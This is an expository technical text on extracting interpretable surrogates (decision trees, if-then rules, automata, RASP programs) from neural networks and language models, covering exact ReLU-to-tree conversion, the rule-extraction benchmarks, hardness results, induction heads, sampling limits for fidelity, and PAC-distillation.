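Many text classifiers add up evidence, as did the logistic regressions that Ramon and colleagues tried to copy with five-question trees. Their weights are unequal, so a single m-of-n rule doesn't describe them exactly either. The tree's size depends on how evenly the weight is spread. If three words have such large weights that the others can never change the answer, a tree with eight leaves is again enough.

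*Parity* needs an even larger tree than majority. Its answer is "yes" if an odd number of the inputs are "yes", so changing any one input always reverses the answer. Every path therefore has to test all n inputs, and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, or 2,097,152 for n = 21. Negation works a little like parity, since a second "not" can cancel the first, but a sentence rarely has more than two or three negations.

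### Converting a network exactly

Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) claims that any neural network can be written exactly as a decision tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves this for feedforward ReLU networks.

The conversion works because a ReLU unit has only two modes, off and on. Once the mode of every unit is known, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Take a network with inputs a and b and two hidden units:

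u₁ = max(0, a + b − 4)

u₂ = max(0, a − b)

output = u₁ − 3u₂ + 1

The tree asks whether each unit is on, and each leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed answer.

| Is a + b above 4? | Is a above b? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 − 3a + 3b |
| yes | no | a + b − 3 |
| yes | yes | −2a + 4b − 3 |

In deeper layers, a unit's total on any given path is also a weighted sum of a and b, so checking whether the unit is on is another test of a and b, with different weights on different paths. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and gives a formula for the number of nodes. Every ReLU unit adds a level to the tree and doubles the number of paths, so a network with hidden layers of two and three units has 2⁵ = 32 paths, and one with N hidden units has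 2ᴺ.

Many of these paths may be impossible, because no input satisfies all the conditions on them. A better measure is the number of *linear regions*, the parts of the input space in which the network is a single weighted sum. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum for a network with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs:

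C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

With two inputs, each unit draws a line across the plane and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Twenty lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. With ten inputs, the same 20 units can produce up to 616,666 regions. The maximum for 20 units is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions, which is possible once there are 20 inputs. More inputs can therefore make an exact tree much bigger, but only up to a limit set by the number of units.

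Depth also raises the number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues describe each layer as folding the input space, so that any division the next layer makes is repeated in every fold. A single layer of 20 units on one input gives at most 21 regions. If the same 20 units form five layers of four, each layer can fold the line into four segments, which gives at least 4⁵ = 1,024 regions.

These figures are for weights chosen to produce very many regions, and a trained network may have far fewer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the maximum number of regions from the average over random weights, for which Hanin and Rolnick derived a separate upper bound.

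An exact tree has a fidelity of 100 per cent, but at this size it explains nothing. A full description of the network with ten inputs and 20 hidden units takes 241 numbers. The leaves of its exact tree could hold 616,666 formulas with 11 numbers each, or about 6.8 million numbers. Following one path doesn't help much either, because every question tests a weighted sum of all the inputs and so repeats the network's own arithmetic in a different layout. If the inputs were the 5,183 word columns of the airline tweets, a person who asked why a tweet counted as negative would get up to 20 questions with 5,183 weights each, and then another formula. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand. They use them to calculate how much each input contributed to the output, and they say that scaling problems may still arise with images.

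Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and a tree has to approximate these curves with straight pieces. Each extra piece adds a branch at every node for that unit, which Monke and colleagues don't consider feasible. Most language models also have attention layers, which multiply activations together, so the output isn't a weighted sum of the inputs even when the mode of every unit is fixed.

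A tree extracted from a layer of 3,000 ReLU units could need a path for each of the 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰³ paths, which is too many to build. Keeping only the paths that real inputs take would reduce this to at most 10,000 paths for a dataset of 10,000 reviews. But in a network this large, nearly every review would probably have its own path, so the tree would be little more than a list of the reviews.

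### Extracting rules layer by layer

Decompositional methods for deep networks give up exactness to work on simpler prediction problems. DeepRED, from 2016, starts by growing a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer, which gives rules with conditions such as "unit 5 is above 0.3". It then grows trees on the layer below to predict when each condition holds, replaces the conditions with the new rules, and repeats this until every condition is about an input variable.

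*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains that the substitution step makes the number of rules grow very quickly. If a rule has two conditions, and N₁ rules describe when the first holds and N₂ when the second does, the method combines every rule for one with every rule for the other, producing N₁ × N₂ rules. A rule with five conditions and ten replacements for each becomes 100,000 rules, and the next layer multiplies these again. REM-D, a more efficient version of DeepRED, has the same problem.

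ECLAIRE, a method by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, replaces whole rules instead of single conditions. For each rule about a hidden layer, it grows one tree from the input variables to predict when all of the rule's conditions hold together. If the trees for two rules yield N₁ and N₂ rules, the total is N₁ + N₂. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer, pools the resulting rules and predicts by a vote among them. With the C5.0 tree algorithm, its running time is at most proportional to the product of the number of layers, the width of the widest layer and the cube of the number of rows, so it doesn't grow exponentially with depth.

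The test networks had two to five hidden layers, with at most 128 units per layer. For each of the three methods, the table gives the fidelity, number of rules and running time in seconds, averaged over five runs. "Tree on outputs" is the pedagogical method, which ignores the hidden layers.

| Task (input variables) | Tree on outputs | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (10) | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 | 88.1% / 9,150 / 391 | 88.2% / 3,337 / 116 | 91.4% / 87 / 4 |
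| Breast cancer, receptor type (1,000) | 93.0% / 22 / 21 | 92.3% / 4,141 / 329 | 92.3% / 1,573 / 155 | 94.7% / 48 / 61 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type (1,004) | 89.3% / 13 / 17 | 89.3% / 599 / 523 | 89.4% / 71 / 129 | 89.4% / 30 / 54 |
| Gamma rays (10) | 85.4% / 58 / 3 | 81.0% / 5,143 / 708 | 81.1% / 3,617 / 356 | 87.4% / 396 / 58 |
| Neutrinos (50) | 94.1% / 151 / 87 | 86.4% / 263 / 3,983 | 87.3% / 1,183 / 2,981 | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 |
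| Letters of the alphabet (16) | 60.3% / 468 / 5 | 4.1% / 16,203 / 2,849 | 4.0% / 13,144 / 1,577 | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 |

The number of input variables is a poor predictor of the number of rules in these results. ECLAIRE extracted 48 rules for a task with 1,000 inputs and 1,219 rules for a task with 16 inputs. The tasks differ in many other ways, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of rules grows because of dimension alone.

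The rule counts for DeepRED and REM-D also vary widely between runs. On XOR, DeepRED's standard deviation is about 16,000 rules, larger than its mean. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to repeated substitution. Trees are sensitive to the sample they are grown on, and each substitution multiplies the resulting differences.

ECLAIRE is clearly better than the other two layer-by-layer methods, but its advantage over a tree on outputs is modest. On the two cancer tasks and the two physics tasks, it gained between 0.1 and 2 points of fidelity and used two to ten times as many rules. On letters it did worse. (Using CART instead of C5.0 raised the tree on outputs to 85.2 per cent on letters, with 1,094 rules of about 12 conditions each, and ECLAIRE to 85.3 per cent with 3,706.)

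XOR is the exception. Its answer is the parity of two of the ten inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. A tree with four leaves computes this perfectly and would agree with the network on about 96.6 per cent of inputs, because that is the network's accuracy. None of the methods found this tree. The tree on outputs had only one leaf, because neither input predicts the answer on its own and the algorithm scores one split at a time. The hidden layers had already combined the two inputs, which probably helped the layer-by-layer methods, but they still used between 87 and 9,150 rules when four are enough.

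Pruning limits the number of rules, usually by forbidding splits at nodes with too few rows. The loss of fidelity depends heavily on how much pruning the method needs. On the neutrino data, most settings of DeepRED and REM-D took more than the six hours allowed. REM-D finished only when a node had to contain at least 2 per cent of all rows to split. Its best result, with a 2.5 per cent minimum, had a fidelity of 87.3 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for ECLAIRE with a 0.08 per cent minimum. On the letters data, the best settings of DeepRED and REM-D required a node to contain 30 per cent of the rows, which is far too coarse to separate 26 letters, and their fidelity was no better than guessing.

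ECLAIRE loses very little under milder pruning. Growing its rules from half of the neutrino data roughly halved the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point. Dropping the least reliable quarter of its intermediate rules also did very little harm.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez searched single layers of deeper image networks for the m-of-n rules with the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy. In the output layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often more than 99 per cent accurate. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate, and they concluded that explaining a network's whole internal logic this way may be impossible. A layer-by-layer method has to extract rules from these inner layers to relate the output to the inputs.

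### Finding and checking small trees

Even if a small tree exists, finding it may take too long. Golea showed in 1996 that extracting the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem without its running time growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

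The difficulty remains even though TREPAN can query the network. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* that finding the best tree is hard even when the algorithm can ask for the function's value on any input. This holds even for functions that have a fairly small tree, one whose size is proportional to the number of variables. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to algorithms that may return a tree several times larger than the smallest one.

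In practice, people use greedy algorithms such as CART, which run quickly but don't guarantee a small tree. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) constructs functions for which a greedy algorithm builds a far larger tree than necessary. If the smallest tree has s leaves, the greedy one has about s raised to a power that grows with s, even when the tree only has to approximate the function.

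Checking extracted rules is a separate problem. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that, for ReLU networks, confirming that a rule holds for every possible input is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to check, but there is no known fast way to confirm that none exists. The result applies to rules that compare single variables with thresholds, rules about weighted sums, m-of-n rules and monotonicity rules (such as "raising this input never lowers that output").

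In his proof, Wurm turns a logical formula into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. The simple rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. A single leaf of an ordinary tree can represent a rule of this form, so the result also applies to trees.

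Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is *consistent*, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and whether it is *exhaustive*, meaning that the rules never allow more than one output for the same input. For threshold, weighted-sum and m-of-n rules, checking exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard, and so is checking consistency if the network has to be a ReLU network. Both checks are trivial for monotonicity rules, because a network with a constant output obeys every such rule. These results matter less for trees. A classification tree is always consistent and exhaustive because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

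He also proves that a finite set of threshold, weighted-sum and m-of-n rules can completely determine a ReLU network's output only if that output is constant. The proof requires the output to be a continuous function of the input, so it limits rules about a predicted number or probability but doesn't rule out complete rules for a yes-or-no answer.

These hardness results all concern the worst case, and extraction from a particular network may be much easier. It can be done in polynomial time if the network's activations have the linear representation property, which a later section covers. Measuring fidelity on 10,000 reviews also doesn't require a proof over all possible inputs. But the results do mean that high fidelity on a sample doesn't guarantee that the rules hold elsewhere, and that there is probably no efficient general way to guarantee that they do.

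### When a small approximate tree is enough

A tree that agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time would still be very useful, and it might be thousands of times smaller than an exact tree. Whether such a tree exists depends on the function and the inputs.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an encouraging example from a network trained on pictures of clothes. The most accurate rule they show for one unit in the first hidden layer requires at least 5 of 13 conditions to hold, which is equivalent to 1,287 plain rules. A rule requiring at least 3 of 4 conditions, equivalent to four plain rules, made only about 1.7 times as many errors as the most accurate rule. A rule with a single condition made about five times as many.

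We can calculate the size of an approximate tree for the majority function. The table shows how often trees with a limited number of questions agree with the majority of 21 features. The third column gives the agreement when all combinations of features are equally likely. The last two columns cover lopsided inputs, where the features split 18 to 3, and close inputs, where they split 11 to 10.

| Questions per path | Leaves | All inputs | Split 18 to 3 | Split 11 to 10 |
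|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58.8% | 85.7% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 67.1% | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| 11 | 924 | 76.5% | 100% | 59.0% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 82.9% | 100% | 63.3% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When most of an input's features agree, a tree with 20 leaves, which tests at most five features, is almost as accurate as one with 705,432 leaves. With 1,001 features, six in seven of which agree, the small tree is still right about 98 per cent of the time. If all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the same tree is right only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

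*Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) draws a similar distinction between being right whenever at least two thirds of the input bits agree and being right on all but a small share of possible inputs. For the second, harder goal, it shows that a set of if-then rules can be much smaller than an exact set, growing exponentially in the square root of n rather than in n. Because these rules can overlap and the paths of a tree can't, a tree won't necessarily shrink as much.

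Allowing a tree to approximate parity doesn't make it much smaller. If a path leaves even one input untested, its leaf is right exactly half the time when all input combinations are equally likely. To agree with the parity of 21 inputs 90 per cent of the time, a tree has to test every input on paths that cover 80 per cent of cases, which takes about 1.7 million leaves.

A small surrogate is therefore realistic if a few variables largely determine the model's output, or if most inputs are far from the boundary between the two answers. Product reviews may well meet the second condition, because many people write them when they are either delighted or angry. But such a tree is much less accurate near the boundary. In the table, the 20-leaf tree is right 99 per cent of the time on lopsided inputs and 55 per cent on close ones. A surrogate for a review classifier could likewise score very well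 overall and still be close to guessing on mixed reviews, where a reader is most likely to want an explanation. Reporting fidelity separately for inputs on which the model was nearly undecided would show this difference.

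## Covering behaviour that depends on context

The calculations above assumed we already had the right yes-or-no features, such as whether a reviewer liked the price. In real text, a word's effect often depends on its position and the words around it, and ordinary if-then rules can't express that dependence concisely.

### Order, distance, counting and negation

The reviews "The first one broke but the replacement works" and "The first one works but the replacement broke" contain exactly the same words, but only the first is fairly favourable. In a table with one column per word, their rows are identical, so no tree grown on that table can separate them, however large it gets.

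The obvious fix is to give each position its own columns, so that the tree can test whether the fourth word is "broke". The tree can then represent word order, but only for one pair of positions at a time. In a review of 100 words, "'broke' comes after 'but'" requires 4,950 rules, one for each pair of positions the two words could occupy. A condition on distance, such as "'not' comes at most three words before 'good'", requires 294 rules. A condition on counts, such as "'broken' appears at least three times", requires 161,700 rules in a review of 100 words and 1,313,400 in a review of 200.

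Each of these conditions can be tested with a single question if someone adds a column for it, such as the number of times "broken" appears. (TREPAN's m-of-n splits do much the same for counting.) But that person has to guess which columns are needed to describe the model's behaviour. For the 5,183 words in the airline tweets, there would be almost 27 million possible columns of the form "this word comes before that one".

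Negation is harder because a rule can't rely on a fixed distance between words. In "It's not fast but good", the word "good" comes three words after "not" and keeps its ordinary meaning. In "I do not think anyone who used it for a week would call it good", it comes twelve words after "not" and means the opposite. A rule that reverses "good" whenever "not" appears within three words before it gets both reviews wrong. The stretch of text that a "not" reverses, called its *scope*, depends on the grammar of the sentence. A plain-language question like ACT's ("does the reviewer call the product good?") avoids this problem only because another language model works out the scope.

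### Rules with variables

Suppose a review compares two products: "I sent the Norvik back and kept the Tamsin." This is favourable if the review is about the Tamsin and unfavourable if it is about the Norvik. If the heading names the product, a person could write the rule in one line: if the heading names X and the reviewer sent X back, answer "no". X is a *variable*, which can stand for any name as long as it is the same name in both places.

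Ordinary if-then rules don't have variables, so each name needs its own rule. A shop with 20,000 products needs 20,000 rules, and none of them will apply to a product that is added next week.

Copying is a more extreme case. Suppose a language model is summarising a review that mentions a designer called Tamsin Quill. Once the summary reaches "Tamsin", the model will probably predict "Quill", even if that name never appeared in its training data. The rule has two variables, A and B. If B came right after A earlier in the text and A appears again, the model should predict B.

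Without variables, every choice of A and B needs a separate rule, because each rule can name only one answer and one token that triggers it. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the single rule becomes 50,257² rules, or about 2.5 billion. That figure assumes that a rule can contain the condition "earlier in the text". If conditions can refer only to fixed positions, each rule has to be repeated for every position where the first A might appear. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, which brings the total to about 2.6 trillion. Training data can't supply most of these rules. Ten thousand reviews of 100 tokens each contain at most a million pairs of neighbouring tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the possible pairs.

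Language models do learn this pattern. Almost all of them are *transformers*, networks whose *attention heads* carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Copying takes two heads in different layers. The first stores, at each position, the token that came just before it, so the position of "Quill" also holds "Tamsin". When "Tamsin" appears again, the second head matches it to the "Tamsin" stored at that position and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the second head an *induction head* and describes how such heads can repeat arbitrary sequences.

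This is a simple form of *in-context learning*. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as picking up and applying new associations from the input, without any change to the model's weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much induction heads matter for it, using synthetic token sequences that a model can only learn to predict from the input. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) predicted no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did a little better. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The tests involve one artificial task, so they don't show that all in-context learning works this way.

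The input can also change the task. "Did the reviewer like the product?" and "Would the reviewer want a refund?" call for opposite answers about most reviews. A prompt might also begin with two sample reviews, a favourable one labelled "blue" and an unfavourable one labelled "green". A capable model will tend to label a third review the same way, and if the prompt swaps the two labels, the model's answers should swap too. A rule that describes this behaviour needs variables for the labels.

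Fixing the request, as in the yes-or-no question about reviews, removes most of this variation. Some remains because a review can contain text like "answer yes to the next question", which may affect the model's output. A surrogate for a general chatbot would first have to identify what the user wants, and would then need a different set of rules for each task.

### Automata from recurrent networks

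Researchers have tried several richer ways of writing rules. The oldest replaces the list of rules with a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol just read. The state it ends in gives the answer.

An automaton with four states can check that a string of 0s and 1s never contains three 0s in a row. Three states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have appeared. The same four states work for strings of any length. Rules about fixed positions would need to check 98 places in a string of 100 symbols, and more in a longer one.

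This is one of the seven *Tomita grammars*, a standard set of small test problems from 1982. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used them to test extraction from *recurrent* networks, which were common in language processing before transformers. A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time, but instead of a named state it keeps a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which it updates after each symbol.

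The method records the hidden states while the network reads many strings, then groups these hidden states into K clusters, each of which becomes a state of the automaton. For each cluster and symbol, it keeps the transition to the cluster the network most often moves to next. A standard algorithm then merges redundant states.

Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions for each grammar, using ten trained networks and 13 values of K. On average, 75 per cent of these produced a correct automaton. The rate was 100 per cent for the simplest grammar (strings made only of 1s) and 50 per cent for the hardest. Many failures came from setting K below the number of states required. The automata for these grammars have only three to six states, and Wang and colleagues left real-world data to future work.

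In some cases, the extracted automaton classified strings of 200 symbols more accurately than the network, which was trained on strings of at most 15 symbols. This counts as a loss of fidelity when the automaton is meant to be a surrogate for the network.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, removed the need to choose K in advance. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two types of question:

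- Does the network accept this string? Running the network answers this.
- Is this proposed automaton equivalent to the network? If not, the algorithm needs a string on which they differ.

The second question is probably intractable to answer exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. Their method builds another automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, then searches for a string that the two automata classify differently and runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* corrects it. If the other automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions and continues the search. The method extracted each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds.

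Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise strings of letters and brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. An automaton needs a separate state for each depth of nesting, so no finite automaton can recognise all such strings. Each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, which had reached a depth of eight when extraction ended.

When a network's behaviour is complicated, the automaton becomes large and the extraction slow. On a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, the method had produced, after three minutes, a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and it then ran out of time.

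Context-dependent behaviour is much harder to cover in natural language. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), Wei, Zhang and Sun write that exact learning methods like L* don't scale to natural language and that the methods that do scale are imprecise. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Wei, Zhang and colleagues identify two obstacles, *transition sparsity* and *context loss*. Transition sparsity means that most combinations of state and word never occur in the data. An automaton with 50 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, needs 500,000 transitions. Context loss means that the automaton loses track of what came earlier in the text. The researchers' method fills in missing transitions and adjusts the others to retain more context. On two natural-language data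 sets, the 2022 version was more precise than earlier methods.

Transformers don't carry a state from one token to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues by treating the activations just before the output as the state. But attention lets every earlier symbol affect those activations directly, so the transformer doesn't compute each state from just the previous state and the next symbol, as an automaton does. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extracts automata from BERT-type transformers, but these were trained on artificial languages that a finite automaton can recognise.

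An automaton is also a poor way to describe copying. To store the fact that "Quill" came after "Tamsin", it needs a separate state for that pair. Storing just one arbitrary pair from GPT-2's vocabulary therefore takes about 2.5 billion states, one for each possible pair, which is also the number of rules needed without variables.

### Rules that look up the training data

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) studied transformers trained on ordinary but fairly simple text. His main model has 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. He tried to match its next-token predictions with *n-gram* rules, which predict the next token from how often it followed similar short sequences in the training data.

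Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens, and it can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. In one story, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb". The best-matching rule finds every place in the training data where a full stop is followed by any one token and then "loved to", and counts what came next. The most common next word is "play", which the model also predicts.

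There are 378 distinct rules with up to seven tokens of context. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. He compared this with a single fixed rule that uses the longest recent sequence, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data. The table shows how often each approach agreed with the model on the most probable token, over about 22,000 tokens from new stories.

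| Maximum tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each prediction | 30.0% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Longest match | 30.0% | 42.5% | 48.7% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

A different measure of closeness raised the best result to 79 per cent. On Wikipedia, the best rules agreed with a larger model 68 per cent of the time.

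These figures are higher than a surrogate could achieve with the same rules, because choosing the best rule requires knowing the model's output, and a surrogate has to choose without it. The longest-match rule, which also chooses without the output, agreed with the model 56.7 per cent of the time. A better way of choosing might close some of the 21-point gap, but Nguyen doesn't offer one. He calls his rules descriptions of the predictions rather than explanations, since they don't show when or why a particular rule applies.

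He trained the same model five times with the data in a different order each time. Predictions that barely changed between runs tended to be close to one of the rules. Some of the other predictions may be noise, which no rule about the text would explain.

The rules also need counts from the whole training set of 480 million tokens, which is far too much for a person to check. They leave out in-context learning, so they cannot predict a name that a story introduces if it never appeared in the training data. Nguyen thinks that current language models go well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that similar rules about categories of words might cover more.

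### Rules written as programs

A program can express a rule with variables directly. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its *select* operation picks positions that satisfy a condition, and *aggregate* collects information from them. To copy, a program first stores the previous token at each position. It then selects the positions where the stored token equals the current one and collects the token found there. This equality test works for every token in the vocabulary.

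In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that convert directly into RASP-style Python code. Each head can read only named variables, such as the token or its position, and must take its information from a single position. Each head starts training with a mixture of possible choices, which gradually narrows to one. This method builds readable models, so it doesn't explain a model that already exists.

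One of their tasks is a small version of copying. The input alternates between letters and numbers, drawn from four of each, and ends in a letter. The program has to output the number that followed that letter earlier, so for "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The learned program got every test case right with the same two steps as an induction head. However, its code has a separate branch for each letter: if the current token is "a", it looks for a stored "a"; if it is "b", it looks for a stored "b"; and so on. It has a variable for the number to copy but none for the letter. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this style would need about 50,000 branches, which is far fewer than 2.5 billion rules but still too many to read.

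The seven other tasks included sorting and reversing short sequences, and the programs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on five of them. The code was often less elegant than a person would write. One sorting program had about 300 lines, and one of its heads looked for a 1 early in the sequence and a 4 later. Accuracy fell with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 points less accurate than standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of training with discrete choices, since a person can write a correct program by hand for many of these tasks.

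*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example of that difficulty. Partway through training on addition, a model with soft choices got every digit of the answer right 90.5 per cent of the time. The program extracted from it at the same point did so only 14.2 per cent of the time.

Friedman and colleagues also trained a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. Its f-score against the correct labels was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for always giving a word its most common label. Part of the code is easy to follow. For instance, a preceding "at" or "In" makes the label "location" more likely. But the full program adds up many small clues, and they acknowledge that learned programs can still be complicated and unintuitive.

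In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary trained transformers instead. They first rewrite the network as a program in a version of RASP, with a line for each path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, can be replaced with linear ones. The program is usually too long to read, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "equals".

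For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first program had 16,201,616 lines and the final one had three. For copying strings without repeated tokens, the method recovered the two-step rule, including a condition that matches any ordinary token with itself. The method can therefore automatically extract a rule with variables from a normally trained transformer.

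Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and tested on lengths up to 150. The networks for eight of 11 algorithmic tasks also worked on the longer sequences, and extraction succeeded for all eight. The networks for 14 of 17 artificial languages worked on longer sequences, and extraction succeeded for nine of them. Extraction failed for every network that didn't work on longer sequences, probably because those networks had not learned a short general procedure.

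All of these networks were small, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. They suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as evidence. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer".

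### Sampling text

Extracting rules of any form requires choosing inputs on which to compare them with the model. TREPAN generates extra rows by drawing each column separately. Applied to text, this method would draw each token independently according to its frequency, producing strings like "the of battery it. was and to". A language model will still output "yes" or "no" for such a string, but a surrogate that matches the model on thousands of them may be useless for real reviews.

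The inputs therefore have to come from real text or from a language model that writes realistic text, and the measured fidelity applies only to text of that sort. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on code completion and bracket matching, then made simplified versions by clustering the activations or reducing their number of dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on new types of input than on familiar ones. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, though in other cases the simplified version did better.

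Even within one type of text, a sample can miss a lot. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on all of 10,000 independently drawn reviews. If the true rate of disagreement is r, the chance of this happening is

(1 − r)^10,000.

If a surrogate agrees with the model on about 10,000 independently sampled reviews, it could still disagree on up to 0.03 per cent of all reviews, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be 300,000 disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million reviews without a disagreement. Real samples are usually weaker evidence because the reviews aren't fully independent. For example, a thousand reviews of the same kettle will probably contain many of the same complaints.

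Rare contexts are also a problem when growing the tree. A phrase or situation that occurs in one review in 100,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 reviews, yet it will come up about 10,000 times in a billion uses. If it does appear, it will probably appear only once, and one row is too little data to justify a new branch.

Lee and colleagues found errors of this kind in programs that count how often each symbol appears in a sequence. One program had a perfect score on its test sample but failed on seven copies of the symbol "4". It counted to seven correctly but output "six" because it had no label for "seven", which was never an answer in its training data. Lee and colleagues tested another model with the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols and found 42 errors. A random sample of 10,000 of those inputs would miss all 42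 more than a quarter of the time. After they added examples with larger counts to the training data, five retrained models made no errors on any of the inputs, but nobody can test a model on every possible review in this way.

Accuracy on single tokens can also be much higher than accuracy on complete answers. When Lee and colleagues trained programs to rank symbols by frequency, the best one got 82.9 per cent of the output tokens right but only 16.5 per cent of the complete answers. A surrogate for a model that writes text would have the same difficulty. If it matched each next token 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce only about 37 per cent of 100-token answers.

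One partial solution is to collect rare contexts deliberately. For example, researchers could gather a thousand reviews with long-distance negation and another thousand that contain instructions, then report fidelity separately for each group. This measures fidelity in those contexts much better, but it doesn't help with contexts that nobody thought to include.

A direct search for disagreements between a network and the model extracted from it can find some cases that random sampling misses. Weiss and colleagues studied an email network that made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples beyond the one they had supplied. Their own method, which used the network's hidden states to guide the search, quickly found that the network accepted "25.net" as an email address. Lee and colleagues searched for errors with a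 logic solver, but the computation it required limited them to small sets of possible inputs.

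## Using a network's internal features to find its tree

Weiss and colleagues looked inside a network to search for disagreements, but looking inside can also help an algorithm find a tree. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proved that an algorithm with access to a network's activations can extract a small decision tree in polynomial time if such a tree exists and the activations represent its paths in a simple way.

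### PAC-distillation

*Distillation* means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it, so extracting a surrogate tree is one kind of distillation. Boix-Adserà adapts a standard definition of learning from examples, *PAC-learning* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let f be the network and g the simple model that the algorithm returns. In *PAC-distillation*, the algorithm succeeds if

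P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where x is a new input from the same distribution as the sample. The left side is one minus the fidelity. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm has to return a tree with at least 95 per cent fidelity for at least 99 per cent of the samples it might draw.

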